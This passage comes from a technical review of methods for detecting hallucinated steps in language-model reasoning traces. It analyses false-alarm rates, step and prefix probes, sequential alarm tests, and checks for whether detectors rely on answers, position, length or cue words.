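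Accuracy on single steps is a poor measure of false alarms per trace. Suppose a detector flags 5% of correct steps, finds 60% of hallucinated ones, and runs on traces like those from Lu's DeepSeek model, where 13.7% of steps are hallucinated. Its accuracy is about 90%. But those traces average 32 steps, and if false alarms are independent, the chance of raising no false alarm over 31 correct steps is 0.95³¹, or 20%. The table shows this chance for other false-alarm rates, and for traces as long as the 154-step ones in the previous section.

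| False alarms per correct step | No false alarm in 31 steps | No false alarm in 154 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 73% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 86% |

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring steps share much of their content, so fewer traces will have one than the table suggests. To measure the actual proportion, one can run the detector on complete error-free traces and count how many trigger it.

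In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) set each detector's threshold to raise one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, then measured recall and delay. The test set had 2,700 short texts written from source documents, and 943 of the texts contained a hallucination. It did not include reasoning traces. Each detector read 33 features per token, such as the token's probability and whether the sources supported the text.

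| Detector | Average delay when it catches the error | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a running sum | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector here also catches the fewest errors. If each missed error counts as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay is between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm limit is generous by a reader's standards, because the texts average about 120 tokens and the limit allows more than one false alarm per correct text. To raise a false alarm on only 1% of correct texts, a detector would need a rate near one per 10,000 tokens.

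A classical result, Lorden's bound, gives the shortest possible average delay as roughly

ln γ / D

where γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and D is the average evidence that each hallucinated token supplies. Itkin estimates D at 3.5, which gives a bound of 1.3 tokens for γ = 100. The best detector is about nine times slower, mostly because its score captures only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence in the features. Recalibrating the score can't recover the rest. The bound also shows what a stricter budget costs. Raising γ from 100 to 10,000 doubles ln γ, and so doubles the shortest possible delay.

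### Lu's step probe

Lu's group built its probe to pick up what each new sentence adds. Averaging every token since the start of the trace hides this, because a 20-token sentence after 600 earlier tokens makes up only 3% of the average. The probe therefore pools the hidden states of the current sentence alone. For a sentence of L tokens with hidden states h₁ to h_L, the pooled vector is

z = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

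αⱼ = exp(wⱼ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ), with wⱼ = (j − 1)/(L − 1)

and the method then scales z to length 1. In a five-token sentence, w takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the weights are about 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.31.

The last token never weighs more than 2.7 times the first, however long the sentence is. In a 50-token sentence it has about 3% of the total weight, compared with 2% in a plain average, so one wrong number at the end can still have little effect on the result. The formula divides by zero when a sentence has only one token, so the code has to handle that case separately.

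| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.878 | 80.4% | 61.2% | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.867 | 78.7% | 64.0% | 0.697 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.933 | 92.7% | 86.3% | 0.673 |

The AUROCs are 0.03 to 0.06 higher than those of a probe that averages the whole trace so far. The DeepSeek accuracy is 92.7%, but a detector that labels every step truthful would score about 86% on the same traces.

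On Llama, using only the sentence's last token gave an AUROC of 0.855. Using 32 statistics of the token probabilities and no hidden states gave 0.747. The choice of layer made less difference than might be expected, with layer 2 giving 0.827 and the best layer 0.880. Lu and colleagues say early layers mainly process low-level information about words, so a sentence's wording may carry much of the signal.

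Lu's group doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but we can estimate one from the accuracy, F1 and base rate. Of 1,000 steps from the DeepSeek model, 137 would be hallucinated. At 92.7% accuracy, the probe misclassifies 73 steps, and an F1 of 0.673 then means it correctly flags about 75 hallucinated ones. It therefore misses about 62 hallucinated steps and flags about 10 of the 863 correct ones, for a recall of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. If false alarms are independent, about 70% of correct 31-step runs would have none.

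That estimate is sensitive to small changes in accuracy, which is reported with a margin of 1.8 points. An accuracy of 91% with the same F1 would imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The published figures therefore fit both a usable alarm and one that interrupts most correct traces. For Llama and Qwen, the same calculation gives false-alarm rates near 11% and 15%, too high for an alarm that stops the trace at the first flag.

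### Early and late steps

Lu's group also split each Llama trace into thirds and scored five versions of the probe on each part, using a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Measure | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | about 0.89 | about 0.82 |
| Accuracy | about 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Precision | 0.74–0.75 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Recall | 0.31–0.34 | over 0.80 |
| F1 | below 0.35 | nearly 0.78 |

The probe finds far more hallucinated steps late in the trace, although it ranks steps worse there. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while recall depends on how many hallucinated steps score above 0.5. Suppose three hallucinated steps early in a trace score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and three correct ones score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The ranking is perfect, but only one hallucinated step passes the threshold. Suppose that later in the trace, three hallucinated steps score 0.9, 0.8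 and 0.6, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. AUROC falls to 0.89 and recall rises to 100%, but the probe also flags a correct step.

Similarly, the probe in Lu's data seems to score every step higher, including the correct ones, as errors become more common. The accuracy, precision and recall in the table imply that about 14% of steps are hallucinated in the first third and 55% in the last, and that the false-alarm rate rises from about 2% to about 33%.

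The reported F1 of 0.35 for the first third doesn't fit the reported precision and recall. Precision of 0.745 and recall of 0.325 give an F1 of 0.45, and no combination within the stated ranges gives an F1 below 0.43. The group may have averaged F1 over traces, many of which have no early error. If the F1 is right and the precision is wrong, precision would be about 0.38, and the early false-alarm rate would be near 5% instead of 2%.

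The low early recall probably has more to do with the threshold than with weak evidence, which Lu and colleagues cite as a partial cause, because the probe separates hallucinated from correct steps better early in a trace than late. A lower threshold for early steps would catch more errors. If the scores of correct and hallucinated steps followed normal distributions with the same spread, the probe, with an AUROC of 0.89, could catch half of the early hallucinated steps while flagging about 4% of the correct ones. About one in four traces would then have a false alarm within the first seven correct steps.

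A builder can't set a different threshold for each third of the trace, because the length of the trace is unknown until the model stops. The threshold can instead depend on the number of steps written so far, and the builder should tune it on separate traces. The tuning should target the first error in each trace. Lu's recall counts all hallucinated steps, and a step that repeats an earlier mistake may be easier to spot than the mistake itself.

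### The prefix probe

Because a step score can drop before the model has corrected its error, Lu's group also trained a probe to estimate the prefix label. This probe takes the pooled vector of the current sentence and the step probe's score as input. It doesn't receive its own earlier outputs, so any information it uses about earlier steps has to come from the hidden states.

Training adds two losses, with a constant that sets the weight of the second:

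L = L_anchor + λ · L_sync

The anchor loss is the usual cross-entropy between the predicted and true prefix labels, with extra weight on the last step so that the probe ends on the right verdict. The synchronisation loss makes the prefix score respond to step alarms. If sₜ is the step score and cₜ the prefix score, it is

L_sync = Σₜ max(0, sₜ − cₜ)² · sₜ²

A step score of 0.9 beside a prefix score of 0.3 adds 0.6² × 0.9², or 0.29, to the loss. A step score of 0.3 beside a prefix score of 0.1 adds only 0.004, so minor fluctuations have little effect. If the step score is below the prefix score, this term is zero. It therefore raises the prefix score after an error but never lowers it, so the anchor loss has to do that after a correction.

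These are the results at the last step, where the prefix score serves as a verdict on the whole trace:

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant guess | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.727 | 78.0% | 73.5% | 0.869 | 0.847 |
| Qwen | 0.811 | 76.1% | 66.6% | 0.843 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek | 0.922 | 87.5% | 51.7% | 0.866 | 0.652 |

Lu and colleagues write in their introduction that the method correctly identifies 78% of traces "as reasoning unfolds". That number matches the Llama accuracy in this table, which uses the score at the last step, when the reasoning is complete. It is only 4.5 points above the 73.5% that a detector would get by calling every Llama answer hallucinated. The baseline LLM-Check has an accuracy of 77.3% on the same traces, although its AUROC of 0.569 means it ranks them barely better than chance.

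The DeepSeek result is much stronger, but a simple average of all hidden states so far does almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.913 and an accuracy of 87.4%. The prefix probe's advantage is similarly small when the test covers every step instead of only the last one. Its AUROCs are then 0.873, 0.880 and 0.880, which are 0.006 to 0.013 higher than those of the simple average. These differences are within the reported margins.

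### Slow recovery after a correction

The Descartes trace from the first section shows how the prefix score behaves when a model recovers. At step 14, before the digression about Descartes' birthplace, the score is 0.22. The first hallucinated step raises it to 0.46, just under the threshold, and the next raises it to 0.77, so the alarm comes one step late. By step 21 the score has reached 0.88.

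The model then returns to the question and writes eight correct steps, but the score falls only from 0.87 to 0.71, so the trace ends with the right answer and the alarm still on. At that rate, the score would need about nine more correct steps to drop to 0.5. Lu and colleagues present the case as a successful recovery and emphasise the downward trend, but a system that acts on the threshold would reject a correct answer. They also observe that, in general, the prefix score rises quickly after an error and falls only after sustained correction.

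The golfer puzzle shows a different problem, which is that the labels may mark the first error too late. At step 12 the model wrongly claims that two compatible clues contradict each other, and the prefix score rises from 0.24 to 0.52, raising an alarm. The labels mark no error until step 24, so this alarm counts as false, but Lu and colleagues call step 12 a critical error and the alarm an early warning. If the labels are late, a detector is penalized for a correct early alarm, and an alarm at step 24 can count as on time when it is actually twelve steps late.

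To measure this kind of behaviour, the group defined eight measures, of which these bear most directly on an early alarm:

- detection lag, the number of steps from the first hallucinated prefix until the score exceeds 0.5
- immediate capture rate, the share of faulty traces with a lag of zero
- lingering time, the number of steps for which the alarm stays on after a correction
- false positive length, the average number of steps in an unbroken run of false alarms

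Detection lag sensibly counts a missed error as a lag equal to the number of steps left in the trace. But it ignores everything before the first error, so a detector whose alarm is on from the first step has a lag of zero and an immediate capture rate of 100%. False positive length isn't a reliable check on such a detector, because it measures how long false alarms last but not how many traces have one. A detector that raised a one-step false alarm in every trace would get the best score possible for any detector that raises false alarms.

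The group published the results only as a radar chart for Llama and Qwen, with every measure rescaled from 0 to 100. Anyone comparing a new detector with this one has to recompute the lags as numbers of steps, and should count an alarm that began before the first error as false.

### Warnings from how the reasoning is organised

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, tried to predict failure without judging whether any sentence is true. They used logic puzzles that ask whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. A solver program supplies the correct answer. The method works as follows:

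1. Use text patterns to sort each sentence of the trace by function, such as planning, assigning a value, checking a clause, backtracking or giving the answer.
2. Compute features of the sequence, including the share of sentences with each function, how often the trace repeats a recent pattern and how varied its transitions are.
3. Standardise the features for each model and difficulty level.
4. Raise an alarm when the combined score of the trace so far passes a threshold.

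Sourav and Balwani set the scaling and thresholds on half of the puzzles and tested on the other half. They chose difficulty levels at which each model solved between 30% and 90% of the puzzles, so that there were enough right and wrong traces to compare. On satisfiable formulas, wrong traces tended to be more repetitive than right ones, although the pattern varied between models.

| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median lead before the answer |
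|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 sentences |

Lead time is measured from the alarm to the answer, so it doesn't show how soon the alarm follows an error. A detector that flags every trace at its first sentence would have full coverage and the longest possible lead time. Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that they have not characterised the drawbacks of their threshold, and say that a practical evaluation would need false-positive rates, precision and a comparison with simple baselines such as length.

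Their other results suggest that the missing false-alarm rate could be high. In a matched comparison, wrong Llama3-8B traces averaged 40 sentences and began giving the answer about 77% of the way through, near sentence 31. A lead of 23 sentences would put the median alarm around sentence 8. Yet the score distinguishes right traces from wrong ones better than chance only near the end. Many of the early alarms may therefore come when right traces score about the same as wrong ones and trigger the detector about as often.

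If half the traces are wrong, 80% coverage and a 10% false-alarm rate would give a precision of 89%. A 60% false-alarm rate would lower the precision to 57%, only slightly better than flagging traces at random.

On formulas with no solution, the method can barely detect failures before the model gives its answer. The models usually failed by claiming to have found a solution. Features of the complete trace, excluding those related to the answer, separated these failures from correct traces with AUROCs between 0.795 and 0.905. When the features came only from the sentences before the answer, the AUROCs were between 0.507 and 0.570.

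### Turning step scores into an alarm

Stopping at the first step that scores above a threshold wastes information, because several moderately suspicious steps together may be stronger evidence than a single high score. Sequential tests add up the evidence and control false alarms over the whole trace. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one called E-valuator, published by Sadhuka and colleagues in 2025. A verifier scores the trace after every step, and the test computes

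Mₜ = p(scores so far | the trace will fail) / p(scores so far | the trace will succeed)

It raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, and Ville's inequality guarantees that at most 5% of successful traces ever reach it, however long they are. The guarantee requires the true probabilities, which a builder has to estimate from labelled traces. Another version sets the threshold from calibration traces. It can detect more failures, but its guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of those traces.

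Suppose a verifier flags 5% of steps in successful traces and 30% in failing ones, independently. Each flag multiplies M by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. Two flags at the start of a trace bring M to 36, which is above the threshold of 20 and triggers the alarm. If the trace instead starts with ten unflagged steps, M falls to 0.05, and it then takes four flags in a row to reach 20. A long correct opening therefore delays the alarm when the model makes an error.

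A method called CUSUM avoids that delay by never letting the evidence fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log-likelihood ratio of step t)

With a threshold of ln 20, or 3.0, two flags in a row always trigger the alarm in this example, since each adds 1.79. But the guarantee is weaker. According to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a threshold of ln γ ensures an average of at least γ steps before a false alarm. Here γ is 20, which is less than the number of steps in an average trace from Lu's DeepSeek model. A builder who expects errors late in long traces would probably prefer CUSUM with a much higher threshold.

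That paper uses CUSUM for a different purpose, to stop a trace once the model's uncertainty shows that it has settled on an answer. This saves computation, but a model can settle on a wrong answer, so the rule can't replace an error detector.

### Stopping, retrying and redirecting

The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) takes the simplest action, halting the model as soon as it flags a step. It runs in parallel with the reasoning model and treats each block of text between blank lines as a step. For every new step, it rereads the problem and all earlier steps, then reports whether there is an error and, if so, which of nine types. Since one flag ends the trace, the false-alarm arithmetic at the start of this section applies directly.

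Whether a new attempt would help depends on why the trace is failing. Subhnil and colleagues divided wrong traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B into three types, using fresh continuations from many points in each trace:

- In a capability gap, the model almost never reaches the right answer, even from the start.
- In a near miss, it could still have reached the right answer from every point they tested.
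- In the remaining traces, one step turns a recoverable attempt into an unrecoverable one.

Capability gaps were the most common type of failure for both models, and fewer than half of the wrong traces were recoverable at the start. Retrying would therefore do little for most failures on these hard mathematics problems. When a single step ruined a trace, it came late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. Stopping exactly at that step would avoid generating only the last quarter or so of a typical trace.

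Subhnil's group also proves that if the same opening can lead to either recovery or failure, no detector can predict the outcome with certainty from the opening alone. The group did not measure how often openings allow both outcomes. A search using continuations sampled from points in the trace located the decisive step to within two steps in 80.4% of cases, after checking an average of 6.6 points per trace. But the search ran on finished traces and used the same continuations that had defined the correct location, so the figure overstates how accurate the search would be with new continuations.

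False alarms can cancel the benefit of retrying, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 traces, 600 would end in the right answer and 400 in a wrong one. The detector stops 240 of the wrong traces, and a new attempt succeeds on 30% of those problems, a gain of 72 right answers. When the detector stops a right trace by mistake, a new attempt succeeds 85% of the time, so 15% of those answers are lost. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step over 31 steps, the detector stops 27% of the right traces and loses 24 right answers, for a net gain of 48. With a 5% rate, it stops 80% of them and loses 72, so the 720 extra attempts produce no net gain.

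A builder might instead try to correct the model's hidden states directly. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that a linear probe on the first reasoning step could predict a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.79, before any error appeared in the text. Four different interventions on this signal failed, so a signal that predicts an error may not help a builder prevent it. Copying hidden states from correct traces into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero.

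Redirecting the model with a prompt worked better in *The Tell-Tale Trace*. Sourav and Balwani tested this on formulas with no solution, of which Llama3-70B had answered 13.3% correctly. Prompting it to try again more carefully lowered accuracy to 10.0%. Prompting it to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions raised accuracy to 85.0% and corrected 44 of the 52 false claims of a solution.

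The solver's labels triggered these new attempts, so the result doesn't show that the early-warning score could have triggered them. The successful prompt also told the model that the formula might have no solution, and none of the formulas in the test had one. A model that always answered that there was no solution would have scored 100%. Sourav and Balwani didn't try the prompt on formulas that do have a solution, where a false alarm could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

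## Testing whether a detector responds to the reasoning or to shortcuts

A detector can rank wrong traces above right ones without evaluating the reasoning. It might instead respond to the final answer, how late a step comes or the length of the trace. These shortcuts can be good enough for spotting wrong answers, but they don't show where the reasoning failed and may stop working on a new model or a new kind of question.

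### Changing or deleting the final answer

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Neither edit fixes flawed reasoning, so a detector that relies on the reasoning should perform about as well as before.

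Here is an invented trace. A tray holds 12 rows of 8 eggs, and 9 eggs break; how many are left?

1. 12 × 8 = 98.
2. 98 − 9 = 89.
3. Final Answer: 89.

FORCE changes step 3 to the right answer, 87, although step 2 still gives 89. REMOVE deletes step 3. Both edited traces keep their original label, which records only that the original answer was wrong. A trace with bad steps but a right answer would be labeled correct. The tests can therefore show that a detector depends on the stated answer, but not that it finds bad steps.

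The group sampled ten traces per question from Gemma-3-27B, GPT-OSS-120B, LLaMA-3-70B, Nemotron-30B and Amazon Nova Pro. The questions came from four benchmarks: BBH-Tracking (following objects as people swap them), GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, and the environment and climate cases in CausalT5K, a set of causal claims to evaluate. The group tested its own detector, TRACT, against seven existing ones. All of them use only text and compare the samples with one another.

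The table averages the published AUROCs over the five models. Each cell gives the result under FORCE, then under REMOVE.

| Detector | BBH-Tracking | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | CausalT5K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of answers (EMR) | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.48 |
| Entropy over meanings (NSN) | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Absence of contradictions (NCP) | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
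| Token similarity (BSC) | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.48 |
| Sentence similarity (NCS) | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.50 |
| Embedding disagreement (SEU) | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| RACE | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| TRACT | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

EMR has to score 0.50 under FORCE, because FORCE makes all ten answers identical and leaves EMR nothing to compare. NSN also scores 0.50 under FORCE for every model, but under REMOVE its score on MATH-500 rises to 0.77 for GPT-OSS and 0.80 for Nemotron. Zollicoffer's group takes this as a sign that NSN responds to the answer's format or availability. REMOVE can also leave the answer in the trace. In the egg trace, it deletes the answer announcement but leaves the number 89 in step 2, so a detector can still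 compare answers.

Three of the similarity measures (NCP, BSC and NCS) change little between the two tests, but outside MATH-500 their averages are mostly close to chance. A detector that assigned random scores would be just as stable, so stability matters only when a detector's AUROC is well above 0.50.

The paper plots the AUROCs of the seven existing detectors on unmodified traces but gives the numbers only for TRACT, so the exact size of each drop is hard to read. A second experiment shows more directly which parts of a trace affect the detectors' scores. The group revealed each GPQA trace one step at a time and recorded how much each new step changed the score. The EMR and RACE scores changed most when the final answer appeared. The NCP, BSC, NCS, SEU and NSN scores changed during the early steps and then levelled off.

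### TRACT

TRACT computes eleven simple features from the ten samples, in three groups:

- Coherence covers the number of question marks per step, the number of words per step and the share of steps no longer than the one before.
- Structure includes whether hedging words such as "maybe" and "however" become more frequent, how irregular the step lengths become, and how many steps the longest sample has.
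- Content covers how much the samples differ in wording at the middle and the end, and how often a trace names the same thing in consecutive steps.

The differences in wording use the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of words that two steps have in common:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

TRACT combines the features without labels. It puts them on a common scale, gives those within a group equal weight, and adds them up with signs fixed in advance.

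A gate reduces the weight of the coherence and content features when steps average close to 28 words, because those features are less reliable in long prose. The gate should keep their weight low as steps get longer, but its formula is symmetric around 28 words, so the features count almost fully at an average of 50 words per step, just as they do at 6.

TRACT has the highest average in every column of the table, although it scores below chance for Nova Pro on BBH-Tracking (0.45). It does not check calculations or inferences. Its success shows that traces with wrong answers differ from other traces in style, length and agreement, and that a detector can pass both tests using those differences alone. Zollicoffer and colleagues accept this and call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

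TRACT was also bound to do well under REMOVE, since it already deletes answer announcements before computing anything. Its scores on BBH-Tracking and CausalT5K are the same with and without the tests. But on MATH-500, its average AUROC falls from 0.79 on unmodified traces to 0.72 under FORCE, and for GPT-OSS it falls from 0.81 to 0.69. These scores should not have changed if TRACT had deleted every announcement and the test used the same traces. Some of TRACT's original signal on mathematics may therefore have come from answers it failed to delete.

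Even with a perfect filter, a detector could still compare answers through the calculations that end each sample. Suppose another sample of the egg problem ends its working with "96 − 9 = 87". If only numbers count, this shares one of five distinct numbers with "98 − 9 = 89", a distance of 0.8. Two samples that end with the same calculation have a distance of zero. The content features alone reach an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH-500, and plausibly much of this comes from measuring whether samples agree on the answer. The structure features can't compare answers this way, and they are the strongest single group on CausalT5K, with an AUROC of 0.66.

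These differences also need error bars, which the results table lacks. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If half the answers were wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about ±0.07.

Agreement between answers is legitimate evidence for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers. Adding EMR to TRACT raised the AUROC for Nemotron on BBH-Tracking from 0.84 to 0.97 on unmodified traces. Agreement becomes a shortcut when a developer presents the resulting score as a judgement of the reasoning.

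### RACE

RACE, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, presented at AAAI, was built to look at the reasoning as well as the answer. It compares one main response with five further samples:

1. A small language model reduces each trace to the steps needed to reach its answer.
2. A second model estimates how strongly the samples contradict each step of the main chain. Steps that the answer attends to more get more weight.
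3. RACE groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are.
4. It measures how uncertain a language model is about the sampled answers after reading the main chain.
5. It computes the share of names and other entities in the raw trace that the shortened chain leaves out, as a sign of speculation.

The score is the unweighted sum of the last four quantities. RACE reached AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.91 for six reasoning models on four sets of factual questions, and it beat the alternatives in almost every case.

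In the group's own ablation on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, removing the comparison of chains lowered AUROC by 0.020 to 0.033, while removing the spread of answers lowered it by 0.002 to 0.022. This suggests that the reasoning matters more than the answers, but the comparison of chains includes a comparison of answers. The model that shortens the traces is given the final answer and keeps the steps that lead to it, so two chains that end in different answers will tend to contradict each other at the last step.

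This may also explain RACE's erratic results under FORCE, where the shortening model receives a wrong derivation with the right answer and has to find steps that connect them. On GPQA Diamond with Gemma, RACE scored 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE. On BBH-Tracking with Nemotron, it scored 0.28 under FORCE and 0.76 under REMOVE. A score of 0.24 means that RACE usually ranked the right traces as more suspicious than the wrong ones. Nobody has tested whether the shortening step causes these results.

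The abstract says RACE detects hallucinations "even when the final answer appears correct". The evaluation can't support that claim, because its labels record only whether the main answer matches the reference. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real question on which three of four sampled responses give the answer "New York City" for different and partly invented reasons. A detector that flagged such a trace would be penalized if the reference answer was also New York City.

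### When the trace makes a probe worse

In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Guo and colleagues found that including the reasoning trace often doesn't help a probe detect hallucinations, though it should if the probe uses the reasoning. They probed the hidden states of Qwen3-8B's answers to TruthfulQA questions, using the same answers with and without the trace before them. The results varied by layer, and at some layers the probe did worse with the trace. They attribute this to the probe picking up the many ways a trace can vary without affecting the answer.

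Their remedy, ARS, trains the probe's input to reflect how firmly the model holds its answer:

1. Take the hidden state at the last token of the trace, in the layer before the output.
2. Add random noise to it and let the model write an answer. Repeat this six times.
3. Mark which of the new answers agree with the original.
4. Train a linear map that moves the hidden states of agreeing answers closer to the original and those of disagreeing answers further away.
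5. Apply the map to new answers and train an ordinary detector on the result.

The first four steps need no correctness labels, and detection needs no extra samples. The table gives AUROCs for a supervised probe before and after applying the map.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.787 → 0.837 | 0.694 → 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.866 → 0.916 | 0.488 → 0.875 |
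| GSM8K | 0.779 → 0.899 | 0.726 → 0.776 |
| MATH-500 | 0.670 → 0.782 | 0.689 → 0.800 |

The gains appear in all eight cases, which is better evidence than any single gain. The MATH-500 test set has only 125 problems, so each AUROC measured on it has a margin of error of at least ±0.08.

ARS treats the trace as context for the answer instead of judging the reasoning, so it can't identify which step is wrong. It would also miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, because the noise would seldom change it.

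The same paper reran two detectors discussed in this report on ordinary traces. RACE scored 0.499 on TriviaQA with the distilled Llama model, compared with 0.818 for the same model and dataset in its own paper. The two papers used different judges and selected their questions differently, but a gap that large needs an explanation before anyone relies on either number. RHD, the detector from Sun and colleagues that uses late layers and attention, scored between 0.51 and 0.62 across both models and all four datasets. RHD had lacked an independent test, and it did much worse in this one than on ReTruthQA.

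### Position in the trace

A detector that scores single steps can use another shortcut. Suppose there are three traces of ten steps each. The first goes wrong at step 4, the second at step 7, and the third contains no error. If every step from the first error onwards counts as wrong, there are 11 wrong steps and 19 correct ones.

A detector can also score each step by its number, without reading it. Of the 209 pairs of a wrong and a correct step, the wrong one comes later in 165, and 14 pairs are ties. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (165 + 7)/209, or 0.82, even though the score contains no information about any error. With a threshold, this detector flags all three traces at the same step, so it can find the first error in at most one of them.

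The shortcut comes from the labels. If only steps 4 and 7 count as wrong, and the steps after them count as correct, the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.50. Comparing only steps at the same position also removes the shortcut, because the score is tied in all 14 such pairs.

Real hallucination labels can be more common in late steps even when annotators judge each step separately. In the Llama traces from Lu and colleagues, about 14% of steps in the first third are hallucinated and about 55% in the last third, as estimated in the previous section. For steps in those two thirds, knowing only which third a step is in gives an AUROC of about 0.73. Lu's probe uses more than position, since its AUROC within each third is 0.82 or higher, but its overall AUROC of 0.878 should be compared with about 0.73 rather than the chance level of 0.50. GeoReason counts every step after an error as wrong,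 which makes a position baseline more important there, but its main comparison doesn't include one.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a reasoning chain will let a model recover the answer. This happens more often for early positions, so a probe could do well by learning position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes, which could learn only how often each position succeeds. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions. The same control would work for error labels.

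Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe gave the step at which a trace becomes unrecoverable a lower score than other steps in the trace. To test whether position explained the drop, they compared that step only with steps at a similar relative position. The drop remained for the 8B model, but they detected no difference for the 4B model, which had about a tenth as many traces. They also scored steps by how far their hidden states lay from those of correct traces, but relative position alone did better than this score.

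### Trace length

Researchers have measured the length shortcut well for whole answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length alone predicted errors on MATH-500 with AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models. The effect was as strong in models without reasoning training as in those with it. The signal transferred poorly to other benchmarks, where AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, though the lengths of wrong and correct traces overlapped heavily. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), length often matches or beats more elaborate detectors of hallucinated answers.

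The effect isn't universal, and length is close to useless on single traces in ReTruthQA. A builder has to measure the effect on the data at hand.

Trace length can also affect the scores of individual steps, although nobody seems to have measured how much. If correct traces seldom run past step 50, a detector can flag every later step and be right most of the time.

Harder questions tend to produce longer traces and more errors, so trace length predicts errors partly because it reflects difficulty. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong traces for the same question. With Qwen2.5-3B, wrong traces still had a higher average error score (0.48 compared with 0.28), but only 18 questions had traces of both kinds. With the distilled DeepSeek model, which had 14 such questions, right traces had the higher average score, but the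 difference wasn't significant.

### Cue words

A model often writes "wait" or "but" when it starts to correct a mistake. If the labels count the steps that follow as hallucinated until the correction is complete, a detector can learn to associate those words with hallucination. It would then flag the error after the model had started to correct it, and would raise false alarms when the model double-checks correct work.

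This is plausible, but the existing measurements are of whole traces. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong traces while controlling for length. Hedging words were denser in the wrong traces on one of two sets of tasks, and self-correction phrases showed no significant difference on either.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* offers evidence that its hidden-state probe relies on more than wording. A classifier based on word counts in the first reasoning step predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the probe. The probe's confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84, so the gap could be small. Word counts are also a weak baseline. Subhnil and colleagues found that text features came within 0.04 of their probe with boosted decision trees, but did worse with logistic regression.

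A builder can test a step detector directly by deleting the cue words, running the model over the edited text and scoring the steps again. A large fall in AUROC would show that the detector depends on those words.

### Labels from an annotator who knew the answer

Lu's annotating model had access to whether each final answer was right, so its step labels may partly reflect the outcome. Neither FORCE nor REMOVE would show that a detector had learned from such labels to predict the outcome, because both tests keep the labels fixed.

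Studies of related tasks suggest that this bias is likely. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a language-model judge ignores a logical error in the steps and looks only at the result. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five language models compared pairs of summaries in which one model had written both summaries. When the judges were told that one summary came from a language model and the other from an older method, 29% to 51% of their verdicts moved toward the choice that the labels favoured.

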